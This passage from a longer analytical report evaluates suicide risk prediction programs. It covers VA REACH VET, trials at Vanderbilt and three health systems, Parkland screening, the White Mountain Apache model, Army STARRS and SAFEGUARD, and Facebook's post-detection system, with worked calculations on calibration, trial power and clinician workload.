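In June 2025 the VA replaced the model with version 2.0, which includes military sexual trauma and partner violence as risk factors and no longer uses race or ethnicity. Senator Jon Tester had introduced a bill in September 2024 that would have required the VA to add risk factors weighted for women, and the VA had also considered pregnancy, endometriosis and other conditions that affect women. The staff response has not changed. Government Executive's *AI-based suicide prevention efforts at VA always have human involvement, official says* (2025) reports that Evan Carey, the acting director of the VA's National Artificial Intelligence Institute, said at the September 2025 hearing that a person either contacts the veteran or first reviews the information and decides whether to.

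Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* summarizes the study behind the new model. The developers used the records of more than seven million veterans from 2016 to 2019 and 650 predictors, over 10 times as many as in the first version. They combined several prediction methods instead of using a single regression. According to the laboratory, the new model identifies more of the people who later die or have another serious health event, flags a group in which risk is more concentrated, and performs equitably across demographic groups.

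These claims are all about detection. Equitable performance would address part of the criticism about women, but a better model does not change what clinicians do once a patient is flagged, which seems to have been the weaker part of the program.

Most of the developers' data come from years when staff were already acting on the old model's flags, which can distort a retrained model. This distortion is probably small for deaths, because the two evaluations found that the program had no measurable effect on them.

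The VA does not appear to have published figures on attempts or deaths among the veterans whom version 2.0 has flagged. The study by Dent and colleagues remains the latest evaluation of the program's outcomes. The VA's January 2026 inventory of its AI systems still includes REACH VET, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA's latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026).

The new version will be harder to evaluate than the first. If researchers again formed a comparison group by applying the model to older records, this time from before June 2025, the old model would already have flagged some of those veterans, so the comparison would measure only what version 2.0 adds to the first version. To estimate the effect of the whole program, they would need records from before 2017, when VA suicide care differed in many other ways. For example, the VA did not adopt standard suicide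 screening for all its patients until 2018.

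## Trials in hospitals and clinics

The VA evaluated REACH VET without randomly assigning anyone, so its researchers had to use data from other veterans and earlier years to estimate what would have happened without the program. Some civilian health systems have randomized patients or clinics. The main outcome of the one completed trial, at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, was whether clinicians chose to ask patients about suicide. A much larger trial in three health systems is counting suicide attempts, but its researchers do not appear to have published any results as of December 2026.

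### A pop-up or an icon

Walsh and colleagues ran the Vanderbilt trial from August 2022 to February 2023 in three divisions of the outpatient neurology clinics, which treat movement disorders, neuromuscular disorders, and problems with memory and behavior. They knew of no earlier randomized trial of a suicide risk model that prompts clinicians. Some patients in these divisions, such as people with Huntington's disease, have a raised risk of suicide, but not all the clinics screened for it.

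When a patient checked in, the model used diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographic data to estimate the patient's risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or more, the software randomly assigned the visit to one of two displays. In one, a pop-up window interrupted the clinician, and an icon appeared beside the patient's details. In the other, only the icon appeared, with the words "elevated suicide risk score," and the clinician had to hover over it to open the same window. The window led to a form for the Columbia scale, a standard set of questions about suicidal thoughts and behavior.

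The ethics board waived patients' consent. Asking for it would have prompted the conversation about suicide that the trial was trying to measure.

| | Pop-up and icon | Icon only | Similar patients a year earlier, no alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 | 832 |
| Clinician chose to screen | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) | – |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) | 64 (8%) |
| Suicidal thoughts or attempts recorded within 30 days | 0 | 0 | – |

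By our calculation, clinicians decided to screen patients about 11 times as often with the pop-up as with the icon. Walsh and colleagues describe the rate as 18 times as high, but that figure is an odds ratio (17.7, 95% confidence interval 6.4 to 48.8). Reviewers found no written assessment for 58 of the 121 patients whom clinicians in the pop-up group had decided to screen. Some clinicians may have screened patients without recording it, and others may have clicked the button without screening them.

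Both groups received the model's output, so the trial compares two ways of displaying a flag. The only evidence on using the model versus not using it is a comparison with the year before, when clinicians documented an assessment for 8% of similar patients. The rate was higher than that in the pop-up group and lower in the icon group. The icon group's rate may have been lower because the same clinicians saw both displays and some came to rely on the pop-up to know whom to ask. If so, the icon might do better in a clinic where it was the only display.

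### Nineteen expected attempts and none recorded

We can also use the trial's figures to check the model's calibration. At their first visit in the trial, the 267 patients in the pop-up group had a mean predicted risk of 3.4%, and the 294 in the icon group had a mean of 3.3%. We calculate that if these predictions were right, about 19 of the 561 patients would have attempted suicide within 30 days. The researchers searched diagnosis codes and medical records and found no suicide attempts, episodes of suicidal thoughts, psychiatric admissions or emergency visits for mental illness.

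Good care cannot explain this, because clinicians chose to screen only 4% of the icon group. The model predicted about 10 attempts in that group. Our calculations for the other explanations are in the table and assume that each patient's risk is independent of the others'.

| Assumption | Expected recorded attempts | Chance of recording none |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions correct, every attempt recorded | 19 | Less than 1 in 100 million |
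| Predictions correct, one attempt in four recorded | 4.7 | 0.9% |
| Risk the same as in earlier hospital data (0.445%) | 2.5 | 8% |

Missing records probably explain part of the zero count. Vanderbilt's records omit attempts treated at other hospitals, and many people never seek treatment. But even if the records contained only a quarter of attempts, a count of zero would be very unlikely. Chance alone is an even weaker explanation, unless the true risk was far below the predictions.

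Poor calibration fits the evidence best. In the 2021 validation of the same model, in settings that did not screen everyone, Walsh and colleagues recorded 29 attempts after 6,517 visits with a predicted risk of 2% or more. That is a rate of 0.445%, so the model overestimated the risk at least 4.5-fold. In settings that did screen everyone, the group with a predicted risk of 4% or more had a recorded rate of 0.22%, so the model overestimated the risk at least 18-fold.

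The researchers knew that they had trained the model on a sample with many more suicide attempts than the hospital's real population, which tends to make predictions too high. They improved the later predictions by rescaling them to match the outcomes of the first five months. But those outcomes came from hospital stays, emergency visits and outpatient surgery, and the researchers warned in the 2021 article that each new setting would need its own recalibration.

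Neurology clinics may differ from those settings in ways that affect the model's predictions. Neurologists prescribe some antidepressants for migraine and nerve pain, so a prescription that suggests depression in a hospital patient may have another explanation in a neurology patient. In the 2021 data, one in 23 patients in the highest-risk group had a visit for suicidal thoughts. At that rate, about 24 of the neurology patients would have had one.

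With no suicide attempts among 561 patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the attempt rate is roughly 3 ÷ 561, or 0.53%. That is about a sixth of the mean predicted risk. The trial cannot show whether the model ranked the neurology patients correctly, because testing a ranking requires at least one attempt.

A badly calibrated model can still be useful for choosing which patients to ask about suicide. Walsh and colleagues set the threshold at 2% because everyone above it belonged to the model's highest-risk group in earlier data, and a model can rank patients correctly even when its predicted risks are wrong. Asking about suicide takes little time, so it may be worthwhile at a risk of 0.4%. Poor calibration would matter more if a hospital used the predicted risks to decide whom to admit.

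Walsh and colleagues call for a larger trial that compares the whole system with usual care. We calculate that, at an attempt rate of 0.445%, such a trial would need about 57,000 flagged patients per group to detect a 25% reduction in attempts. The three neurology divisions flagged 561 patients in six months, so they would take about a century to flag enough patients for both groups.

### How many alerts clinicians will act on

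The model flagged 596 of 7,732 visits, or 8%, so clinicians did not have to screen everyone. The trial involved 71 clinicians, including doctors, psychologists and nurse practitioners. By our calculation, each saw an average of about eight flags in six months, four of them pop-ups. Even with so few pop-ups, clinicians did not choose to screen in 58% of the pop-up visits. They might choose to screen even less often if pop-ups came every day.

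Clinicians could type comments into the alert, and they left 40. Of these, 32 were about whether they had screened the patient or whether the result was negative, four called the alert inappropriate for the patient, and two said the clinician had put off the screening. The comments don't reliably show what clinicians thought of the alerts, since clinicians left none in 93% of visits, and those who found the alerts useless may have closed them without commenting. Walsh and colleagues cite focus groups on other kinds of alert, in which clinicians preferred passive displays but admitted they might not notice or use them.

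From the 2021 data, we calculate that a 2% threshold would have flagged about 22 visits a day across the hospital's settings without universal screening. About once every 10 days, a flagged visit would have been followed by a recorded suicide attempt. A clinician would therefore see about 225 flags for each attempt (the number needed to screen), and would rarely learn which flag had preceded one.

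Responding to a flag can take more work than producing it. Because the Vanderbilt alert prompted only an assessment, the trial did not test whether the clinics could provide care to everyone whose assessment was positive. The researchers suggest adding treatment recommendations to later versions of the alert.

### A trial in three health systems

Stumbo and colleagues designed a trial to test the model that flagged Ruth in the opening example. It takes place in the behavioral health clinics of three health systems that helped develop the model and already had extensive suicide care.

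| System | Clinics | Patients a year | Suicide care before the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Permanente Northwest | 10 | About 50,000 | Depression questionnaire at all outpatient office visits since 2007, Columbia scale since 2012, safety plans, caring contacts and CBT |
| Henry Ford Health | 4 | More than 60,000 | Zero Suicide, with universal screening, safety plans and therapists trained in CBT |
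| HealthPartners | 39 | About 58,000 | Depression questionnaire since 2007, with the Columbia scale and safety plans added later |

The clinics start using the model in three randomly ordered waves. Before its start date, a clinic relies on the ninth question of the depression questionnaire, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm in the past two weeks. A patient who reports such thoughts on more than half the days should get a full assessment with the Columbia scale. After the start date, a patient flagged by the model should get the full assessment even if they skipped or refused the questionnaire or, like Ruth, answered "not at all."

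The model can therefore help only people whom the questionnaire misses, and only if they then disclose their suicidal thoughts in the assessment and accept care that works. Some of the others it flags will already be in treatment for long-standing suicidal thoughts, and some will have answered yes on the questionnaire and would have been assessed anyway. Stumbo and colleagues will count the patients whom only the model identified.

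#### What existing screening does to the comparison

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model flags half of the people who will attempt suicide, and that the questionnaire would have found half of those. The model can then affect only a quarter of attempts. If clinicians assess half of these patients, a slightly larger share than they chose to screen at Vanderbilt, and the care that follows halves the patients' risk, attempts across the clinics will fall by about 6%. In clinics with no screening, the same model and care would reduce attempts by about 12.5%.

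We estimated earlier that, at best, the trial could detect a reduction of about 12%, so it could easily miss the smaller effect. Even if the trial finds no effect, the model may still help in clinics that don't screen patients. Richards and colleagues found their 25% reduction in attempts in primary care clinics that had no population-based screening or systematic follow-up before the program began.

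Some HealthPartners patients in the "before" period may already have received help because of the model, which also complicates the comparison. The organization's health plan has used the model in care management since 2019, and eight HealthPartners primary care clinics tried it in a pilot for patients with opioid use disorder.

#### Which visits count

The trial will count suicide attempts within 90 and 180 days of a visit, but its protocol is inconsistent about which visits count. The summary refers to visits at which the model identified someone as at risk, compared with the period before the model was introduced, while the methods section uses all behavioral health visits.

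The researchers expect the model to flag 4% to 5% of patients, so counting all visits would mix the program's effect with the outcomes of many patients it never reached. Counting only flagged visits would avoid this, but the team would then have to run the model on the earlier records to find the patients it would have flagged. Comparing flagged patients with everyone seen before the start date could make even an effective program look harmful, because flagged patients start at higher risk.

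Both approaches are still open to detection bias when counting nonfatal attempts. Death counts are less vulnerable to it, but there will be far fewer deaths.

#### The position in December 2026

Syfrah (2023), a website that republishes entries from the US trial registry, lists the study as NCT06060535. The entry gives a planned enrollment of 394,000, a start date of October 2022 and a completion date of January 1, 2026. The only primary outcome is suicide attempts within 90 days. When the researchers last updated the entry, in December 2025, they still described the trial as enrolling by invitation.

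It is not unusual for a study that needs death records to be published a year after follow-up ends. Meanwhile, many health systems are moving toward using suicide risk models without evidence that they help, according to the fuller registry description in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Implementation of Suicide Risk Models in Health Systems*. The description gives this as one reason for the trial.

### Finding more people at Parkland

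In February 2015, Parkland Health, which serves many uninsured and low-income patients in Dallas, began screening every patient by asking about suicide, without using a risk model. Psychiatric News' *Universal Suicide Screening Uncovers Many Hidden At-Risk Patients* (2026) describes a study, led by Beth Childs, of 5.2 million visits in the five years before and the five years after the change.

| | Before | After |
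|---|---|---|
| Visits at which staff identified suicide risk, all settings | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Outpatient visits only | 0.04% | 1.6% |

Identification rose fivefold overall and 40-fold in outpatient clinics. The relative increase was largest among older adults, Black patients, uninsured patients, and people who were divorced, separated or widowed. Among Spanish-speaking patients, identification stayed below 1%, which suggests that the questions or the way staff ask them work less well in that group.

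The effort did find people at risk, and Psychiatric News reports that it "paid off." The figures do not show how many of these patients received a safety plan or therapy, how many would have sought help anyway, or whether fewer of them attempted suicide. They also do not show how many more people Parkland found, because the study counted visits. One person who came to the emergency department 10 times could account for 10 identifications. A nearby psychiatric facility also closed in 2018, which sent more psychiatric patients to Parkland and would have raised the rate even without screening.

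The additional work is easier to estimate. If half of the 5.2 million visits came after the change, we calculate that staff identified risk at about 73,000 more visits over five years than they would have at the old rate, or 40 more a day. A 15-minute appointment for each, the length that Ross and colleagues assumed, would occupy about two full-time clinicians. Longer assessments, therapy and follow-up calls would require many more. Childs and colleagues say that screening was feasible in a busy system with limited resources, but that researchers still need to measure the cost of follow-up, including for patients who screen positive but are in no immediate danger.

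Comparing the number of attempts in Parkland's records before and after screening began would be misleading, because the screening and the new diagnosis codes introduced eight months later probably both raised the number recorded. It would be better to use death records to compare Parkland's patients with patients at similar hospitals.

### Other deployments

Kaiser Permanente Northern California has used a risk model in a virtual mental health program that handles more than 5,000 first appointments a month. *Predicting and Preventing Suicide at Entry to Mental Health Care* describes how patients, clinicians and managers helped design the workflow to find "silent sufferers" who do not volunteer their suicidal thoughts. It covers the model's validity for first appointments and the training of clinicians, but does not report whether patients made fewer suicide attempts.

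#### The White Mountain Apache Tribe

The strongest claim of benefit to patients comes from a much smaller program. The White Mountain Apache Tribe in Arizona runs its own system for recording suicidal behavior and sending case managers to the people involved. In 2017 it asked researchers at Johns Hopkins University to help identify those at highest risk. *Addressing Health Disparities through Community Engagement in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Prevention Science* (Haroz, Goklish and colleagues, 2026) describes how the partners built a model from 10 years of the Tribe's records. It also cites a 2021 study by Coley and colleagues, published after the Tribe's model was built, which found that a suicide model in a large health system performed far worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients than for other groups.

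The model predicted attempts within 12 months of a person's last referral with an AUC of 0.87. The Tribe's existing method, which treated anyone with a past attempt as high-risk, had an AUC of 0.57. Case managers asked for a simple high- or low-risk label and preferred a threshold that produced few false alarms. They reasoned that they would identify some of the people the model missed by using their own judgment when they met them.

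The researchers then followed about 400 people. Case managers reached more of those at highest risk when they used the model, and these people had fewer suicidal behaviors. Haroz and colleagues conclude that the model helped reduce the risk. But the study did not randomly assign anyone. It compared people from before and after staff began receiving the model's labels. The data run from 2017 to 2022, so the pandemic could have changed both suicidal behavior and the chance that anyone recorded it. The result also depends on those of the 400 whom the model labeled high-risk, a group kept small by a threshold chosen to limit false alarms.

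A randomized trial should provide better evidence. BiotechHunter's *Native-RISE (Risk Identification for Suicide and Enhanced Care)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists a planned size of 1,687 people, a start date of December 2024 and a completion date of September 2028 for the main results. The trial uses a newer algorithm. Syfrah reports that the algorithm's developers used more than 330,000 visits to predict attempts and deaths within 90 days, with an AUC of 0.83.

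Clinicians in both groups receive a notice of the patient's risk, and all patients get a card listing sources of help. In one group, a case manager also sees the algorithm's label and makes brief contact with the patient. The trial can show whether this contact adds anything to the notice, which is useful to know given how weakly clinicians responded to the icon. It cannot show what the algorithm adds to ordinary care because, as at Vanderbilt, clinicians in both groups receive the model's output.

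The same project has studied how to combine a model with screening. *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* compares two rules, using emergency visits from 2019 to 2021 at an Indian Health Service facility that screened every patient. A parallel rule flags a patient if either the model or the screening is positive, which finds more of the people who will attempt suicide but raises more false alarms. A serial rule flags a patient only if both are positive, which raises fewer false alarms but misses more of those people. The study measures only detection, but how to combine the two is also a practical question in the three-system trial.

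#### Outside the United States

No health system outside the United States appears to have published patients' outcomes from a trial of a suicide alert based on health records. *Risk Alert System to Facilitate Universal Suicide Risk Screening in Emergency Care* (López-Fernández, Rodríguez Valderas and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in Catalonia, Spain, to flag people who come to an emergency department for reasons other than self-harm. It cites studies in which 39% to 60% of people who died by suicide had visited an emergency department in the preceding months or year without being screened.

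The project has better outcome data than most. Catalonia's public health system covers all residents, and the researchers can link about three million emergency visits by 603,098 people to death records and a register of psychiatrist-confirmed self-harm. They also count injuries of undetermined intent and some probable self-harm, because hospitals often fail to code self-harm.

López-Fernández and colleagues are building a prototype that staff will not use with real patients. They say the project will not test whether alerts improve detection, change what clinicians do or help patients, and they leave those questions to later studies. They expect to publish their main results, on the models and the software, in spring 2027.

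## Prediction in the armed forces

Armed forces have more information about their members than hospitals have about their patients. The US Army's records cover rank, deployments, criminal offenses and registered weapons as well as medical care. The Army Study to Assess Risk and Resilience in Servicemembers (Army STARRS), which the Army sponsored with NIMH, built models of suicide risk from these records. The models stayed in research until 2026, when the Army began using updated versions to choose soldiers for randomized trials.

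Those trials were still enrolling soldiers in August 2026. The published studies of the STARRS models and the Army's suicide prevention tool for leaders, and the registry entries for current trials, include no finished evaluation of whether a US military algorithm reduced suicide attempts or deaths.

### Suicide after a psychiatric hospital stay

The STARRS team linked more than 50 data systems to the records of every soldier on active duty from 2004 to 2019, according to the Military Health System's *Suicide prevention initiative SAFEGUARD intends to ‘connect warfighters with skills and support’* (2026). The team built separate models for different periods, such as during outpatient mental health treatment and in the years after a soldier leaves the Army. It also modeled violent crime and sexual violence, according to *The Army Study to Assess Risk and Resilience in Servicemembers (Army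 STARRS)*, a review of the program.

In *Predicting Suicides After Psychiatric Hospitalization in US Army Soldiers*, Kessler, Warner and colleagues (2015) studied 53,769 hospital stays by 40,820 soldiers from 2004 to 2009. Within 12 months of discharge, 68 soldiers died by suicide while still on active duty, a rate of 264 per 100,000 people a year, compared with 18.5 in the whole Army. The researchers used penalized regression to select 73 of 421 possible predictors, and the resulting model had an AUC of 0.85.

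| Predicted risk | Hospital stays | Suicides | Share of suicides | Suicides per 1,000 stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 5% | 2,689 | 36 | 52.9% | 13.4 |
| Next 5% | 2,687 | 6 | 8.8% | 2.2 |
| Next 35% | 18,820 | 20 | 29.4% | 1.1 |
| Lowest 55% | 29,573 | 6 | 8.8% | 0.2 |

The PPV in the highest-risk group was 1.3%, or one suicide for every 75 stays. That is nearly five times the rate among veterans flagged by REACH VET, 0.28% of whom died by suicide within six months, even though the soldiers were followed for only about four months on average (our calculation). The main reason is that suicide is more common among people who have just left a psychiatric ward.

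The maximum benefit is still small. Suicides in the year after a hospital stay made up 12% of Army suicides, so we calculate that the highest-risk group accounted for about 6% of all Army suicides, or six deaths a year. If care reached the whole group and reduced deaths by 17%, the figure Ross and colleagues used for follow-up contact, it would prevent about one death a year. With the 53% reduction they used for CBT, it would prevent about three.

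The model's accuracy is also uncertain because the estimate is based on only 68 deaths. By our calculation, the true share of suicides in the highest-risk group could be from 41% to 65%, given the role of chance. The researchers also chose this version of the model partly because it scored best on that measure, which tends to overstate how well a model will do on new patients. The model was much worse at identifying soldiers who would attempt suicide and survive. The 5% it rated as highest risk accounted for only 9.1% of these attempts.

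### Soldiers who deny suicidal thoughts

Soldiers' annual medical examination, the Periodic Health Assessment, includes questions about suicide. *Predicting suicide attempts among US Army soldiers using information available* (Naifeh, Edwards et al., 2025) analyzed more than a million of these assessments from 2014 to 2019. Soldiers who had denied being suicidal accounted for 95% of the attempts in the following six months. James Naifeh, a psychologist at the military's medical university, said that 99.8% of soldiers had denied being suicidal, according to a university article quoted by Military Health System. He said soldiers are less likely to report suicidal thoughts when the Army may see their answers than when the answers are anonymous or confidential.

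Administrative records are attractive because they don't depend on what soldiers choose to disclose. Naifeh and colleagues' model, which combined the assessments with these records, had an AUC of 0.79, and the quarter of soldiers with the highest scores made 69.5% of the attempts. We calculate that this quarter attempted suicide at 2.8 times the average rate.

*A Machine Learning Approach to Identifying Soldiers in the U.S. Army*, by Paine, Maggio and colleagues, presents a second pair of models, which predicted suicide deaths and nonfatal attempts separately over 24 months. The researchers used 1.9 million assessments of 668,684 soldiers.

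| | Nonfatal attempts | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Share of events in the highest-risk group | 46.5% (top 10%) | 18.6% (top 5%) |
| Characteristics that raised predicted risk | Female, younger | Male, non-Hispanic white |

Soldiers' predicted risk of a suicide attempt was only weakly related to their predicted risk of dying by suicide (correlation 0.29), so a program that selects soldiers by their risk of an attempt will miss many of those who die. Workload is also a limit, because we calculate that flagging the top 10% of about 386,000 assessments a year would mean offering care to roughly 39,000 soldiers.

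Psychiatric history was the most important type of predictor in both of Paine and colleagues' models. Soldiers who avoid mental health care because they fear for their careers have less psychiatric history on record, so this fear may weaken the models as well as questionnaires.

### A civilian model tested on sailors

A military health system could use an existing model instead of building its own. In *External Validation and Updating of a Statistical Civilian-Based Suicide Risk Model*, Ripperger, Kolli and colleagues (2023) applied Vanderbilt's model, which was later tested in neurology clinics, to the 2007–2017 records of 260,583 sailors treated in and around Naval Medical Center Portsmouth in Virginia. They then retrained it on Navy records. The outcome was suicidal behavior recorded on the day of a visit or in the next 30 days.

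| Model | Visits used for testing | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian model, unchanged | Navy branch clinics | 0.77 |
| Retrained on Navy records | Same years, different patients | 0.92 |
| Retrained on two years of Navy records | The following three years | 0.75 |

The last row is the best guide to how a retrained model would perform in use, because clinics apply a model to visits later than the ones it was trained on. Retraining did not improve performance on that test. Ripperger and colleagues conclude that the Navy might be able to avoid the cost of developing its own model. Naifeh, by contrast, thinks that extending the Army's approach to the other services would first require building and testing models on each service's data. The same caution applies to forces outside the United States, whose records and medical care differ more.

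The civilian model ranked sailors fairly well, but its predicted risks did not match the observed rates, a problem also seen in Vanderbilt's neurology clinics. Among the tenth of clinic visits with the highest scores, the number needed to screen was 366. We calculate that flagging those visits would produce about 22,000 flags a year, about 60 of which would precede recorded suicidal behavior. The study used old records, and no clinician acted on the scores.

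### The trials that began in 2026

The Army's current trials are part of an initiative called SAFEGUARD. *SAFEGUARD* (Nassif, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes its three programs. The planned trial sizes come from registry entries: Uniformed Services University's *Life skills training for Soldiers at their first duty station* for Level Up, Veeva for Operation Life Force, and Uniformed Services University's *Evaluation of a Telehealth Case Management Intervention to Prevent Suicide Among Soldiers* for Pathfinding.

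| | Level Up | Operation Life Force | Pathfinding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | New arrivals at Fort Hood, Texas | Soldiers at Fort Hood | Soldiers leaving psychiatric wards nationwide |
| Use of an algorithm | None at first | Selects soldiers at their annual assessment | Estimates risk at discharge |
| Program | Group session, app, coaching messages | Remote group training in DBT skills | Six months of remote case management |
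| Comparison group | One-session Army training | Surveys only | Usual care |
| Planned size | 5,000 | 2,400 | 1,500 |

The main outcome in all three is suicidal behavior over 12 months, from soldiers' own reports and from administrative records.

Nassif and colleagues, who include Kessler, designed SAFEGUARD partly because REACH VET did not reduce deaths. They suggest that REACH VET may have failed because it covers a broad population and lets local staff choose the care. SAFEGUARD instead uses a separate model for each point in a career and pairs each model with a specific program. Kessler described a roughly threefold gain in detection for recently hospitalized veterans, which supports the narrower models, but only the trials can show whether the paired programs work better.

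The two trials that use an algorithm differ in what they can test. Operation Life Force recruits soldiers with high scores, so it can show whether the training helps flagged soldiers but not whether it would help others as much. Nassif and colleagues describe Pathfinding as a program for high-risk soldiers too, but according to its registry entry on TrialX, the researchers will recruit from across the full range of predicted risk. If they do, they can test whether soldiers with high scores benefit more. Nassif and colleagues acknowledge that the soldiers with the greatest need may not benefit most from the programs.

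The outreach trial by Simon and colleagues raises a concern about Operation Life Force, because online training in dialectical behavior therapy (DBT) skills seemed to increase self-harm among patients who had not asked for the training. The Army's version uses live groups and helps participants build a personal crisis plan, which they call a "Mental Toughness Action Plan" to avoid the stigma of suicide prevention. Veterans in a similar group program made fewer actual suicide attempts than those who received usual care, but there was no clear difference on the trial's broader main measure.

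Pathfinding is too small to reliably detect anything but a large effect. We calculate that if 10% of the comparison group attempted suicide within a year, the trial could reliably detect only a reduction of about 44% or more. At the death rate in the 2015 study, about two soldiers in each group would die by suicide. Detection bias could also hide a benefit, because Pathfinding's case managers keep assessing participants' risk and write up each session in the medical record.

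### Programs without an algorithm

The Army has finished one evaluation of a suicide prevention tool with suicide attempts as an outcome, but the tool is a guide for leaders, not a predictive model. The Behavioral Health Readiness and Suicide Risk Reduction Review (R4) prompts sergeants and officers to look for risk factors in their soldiers, talk with them face to face and arrange help. *Suicide Behavior Results From the U.S. Army's Suicide Prevention Leadership Tool Study* (Curley, Duffy and colleagues, 2022) compared a division that received R4 in May 2019 with one that did not. Soldiers filled in anonymous surveys at the start and after six and 12 months. The table covers the 2,655 soldiers whose first and last surveys the researchers could match.

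| Reported for the past 12 months | R4 division, before | R4 division, after | Comparison division, before | Comparison division, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts, plans or attempts | 13.6% | 11.4% | 12.9% | 9.2% |
| Suicide attempt | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.7% |

The comparison division improved at least as much without the tool as the R4 division did with it, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. In a before-and-after study of the R4 division alone, the improvement would have looked like an effect of the tool. Curley and colleagues suspect that leaders in the comparison division tried harder because they knew about the study, and that the repeated surveys had some effect.

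The researchers nevertheless judge R4 better than the status quo, citing "weak evidence of effectiveness." That evidence comes from the battalions that used R4 most, where two soldiers (0.2%) reported a first suicide attempt in the first six months, compared with 25 (1.2%) in the comparison division. By the end of the year the difference had nearly disappeared (0.9% versus 1.1%). The researchers point out that battalions that chose to use R4 more may already have been better at suicide prevention. Only 38% of leaders in the R4 division had used it with any soldier by the end, so the study is a weak test of what R4 could do if leaders used it consistently.

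At Fort Carson in Colorado, analysts compared new arrivals who had gone through a screening program with those who had not. Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that about one in 60 unscreened soldiers had reports of suicidal thoughts, roughly twice the risk among screened soldiers. The base then began screening every new arrival. Reported thoughts are a surrogate outcome for suicide attempts and deaths, and an especially doubtful one here because soldiers hide such thoughts from the Army.

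Trials can test suicide prevention treatments without an algorithm. Nassif and colleagues cite research in which brief CBT and supportive contact after a psychiatric hospital stay reduced suicide attempts. *Caring Letters for Military Suicide Prevention* (2011), a registry entry, describes a randomized trial of letters to service members and veterans after inpatient psychiatric care, with suicide and self-inflicted injury as its main outcomes. If such care works, an algorithm could help decide who gets it first.

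### Commanders, careers and turnover

In a civilian clinic, a flag normally goes to a clinician, but military suicide prevention also involves a soldier's commanders. The U.S. Army's *Unit Leader Guide to Suicide Prevention* tells leaders to use "visibility tools" that assess risk and protective factors, and to run a forum in each unit. Kessler and colleagues warned in 2015 that intensive care after a hospital stay might draw "undue scrutiny by nonmedical leaders" and damage soldiers' careers. For every soldier in their highest-risk group who died by suicide, about 74 others would have faced that scrutiny. Some of those others might have benefited from the care, since nearly half of the highest-risk stays were followed by an attempt, another hospital stay or an accidental death.

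Confidentiality therefore affects a program's effectiveness as well as its fairness. If soldiers learn that a high score can reach their commander, they may avoid the mental health care that the models rely on for data. The R4 researchers limited this risk in their surveys by collecting no names and giving commanders only combined results after the study ended. A program that offers care to particular soldiers cannot keep them anonymous.

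Turnover makes it hard to follow soldiers over time. More than half of the soldiers in the 2015 study, about 22,000, left active duty within a year of a hospital stay. The 68 deaths in the study do not include any suicides after soldiers left. In the R4 study, the researchers could match a survey a year later to only 27% of the soldiers who initially agreed to take part (our calculation). Operation Life Force excludes soldiers who expect to leave, move or deploy within 12 months, which makes follow-up easier but omits people going through major changes. Leaving the Army also carries risk. Nassif and colleagues report that, in a STARRS model for departing soldiers, the 10% with the highest scores accounted for nearly 45% of the suicidal behavior in the first year after service.

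Even the whole US military has too few suicides to test quickly whether a program reduces deaths. Nassif and colleagues report 523 suicides in 2023, and GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026) reports 471 in 2024, a 10% fall that could be due to chance. Detecting a 10% reduction requires about 1,600 deaths in the comparison group. We calculate that if the military randomly assigned half its members to a program, it would take more than six years for that many deaths to occur in the other half.

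GAO's report covers the suicide prevention training that service members must take every year, not algorithms. It found that none of the services had fully assessed whether the training works. Only the Air Force had a document it considered an evaluation plan, but it did not meet all of the Department of Defense's requirements. The department's suicide prevention office did not receive data on who had completed the training. The Army's database contained more than 600 differently labeled courses, and officials could not confirm which of them counted. An evaluation of a risk algorithm would need much more detailed records, showing whom the model flagged, who reached them and what care they received.

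## Social media and school monitoring

Social media companies and makers of school software can read what people write as they write it, which hospitals can't do, but they learn much less than hospitals about what happens to those people afterward. Facebook has published counts of the emergency visits prompted by its detection system. As of December 2026, no independent researcher appears to have measured whether the system reduces suicide attempts or deaths.

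### How Facebook's system works

Facebook used to rely on friends and relatives to report worrying posts, but many posts went unreported or the reports came too late. In 2017 it began using machine learning to find them. Guy Rosen (2017), in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, announced an expansion of the system, Facebook (2018) explained the software on its engineering site, and Card (2018), in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*, wrote an account for general readers. They describe four steps:

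1. Software scores each post on its wording, the comments under it, and details such as the time of day and the day of the week.
2. If the score is high enough, the post goes to a trained reviewer.
3. If the reviewer thinks the person may be at risk, Facebook shows them support options, such as a helpline number or a suggestion to contact a friend.
4. If the danger seems imminent, Facebook may ask local authorities to make a wellness check.

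Posts that users report go through the same review, and the software sets the order in which reviewers see them. Rosen says that reports marked as urgent reached local authorities twice as fast as others. For live video, reviewers can also see which moments drew the most comments, reactions and reports, and the software has identified some videos that might otherwise have gone unreported.

The first version of the classifier split text into short chunks, raising the score for chunks common in suicidal posts and lowering it for chunks common in other posts. Engineers later added neural networks that treat words with similar meanings alike. They trained one of these on comments under posts that reviewers had escalated for possible in-person help. Friends of people in immediate danger tended to write comments like "Tell me where you are," while comments on less urgent posts were more like "Call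 anytime." A final model combines the text scores with the other details, and text accounts for 80% of its weight.

Early versions raised too many false alarms because people often joke about wanting to die, for example over homework. Card says the breakthrough was a better set of harmless examples. The team used posts that friends had reported but reviewers had judged not to show a person at risk, and many of these were such jokes.

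The labels for this training came from reviewers' decisions, so the classifier predicts what a reviewer will decide. Mason Marks, then a visiting fellow at Yale Law School, objects in The Regulatory Review's *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (2019) that Facebook does not know which of the people who wrote these posts went on to attempt suicide. If reviewers are poor at identifying people who will attempt suicide, a classifier that always agrees with them will be too. The three Facebook posts give no sensitivity or PPV for predicting either reviewers' decisions or suicide attempts.

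In 2021 Facebook warned on two of the posts that the details might be out of date. Meta, which now owns Facebook and Instagram, describes the same sequence for both platforms on its suicide prevention page.

### What the published counts leave out

| Published | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Over 100 in a month | Wellness checks after the software detected a post |
| September 2018 | Over 1,000 since 2017 | Wellness checks after the software detected a post |
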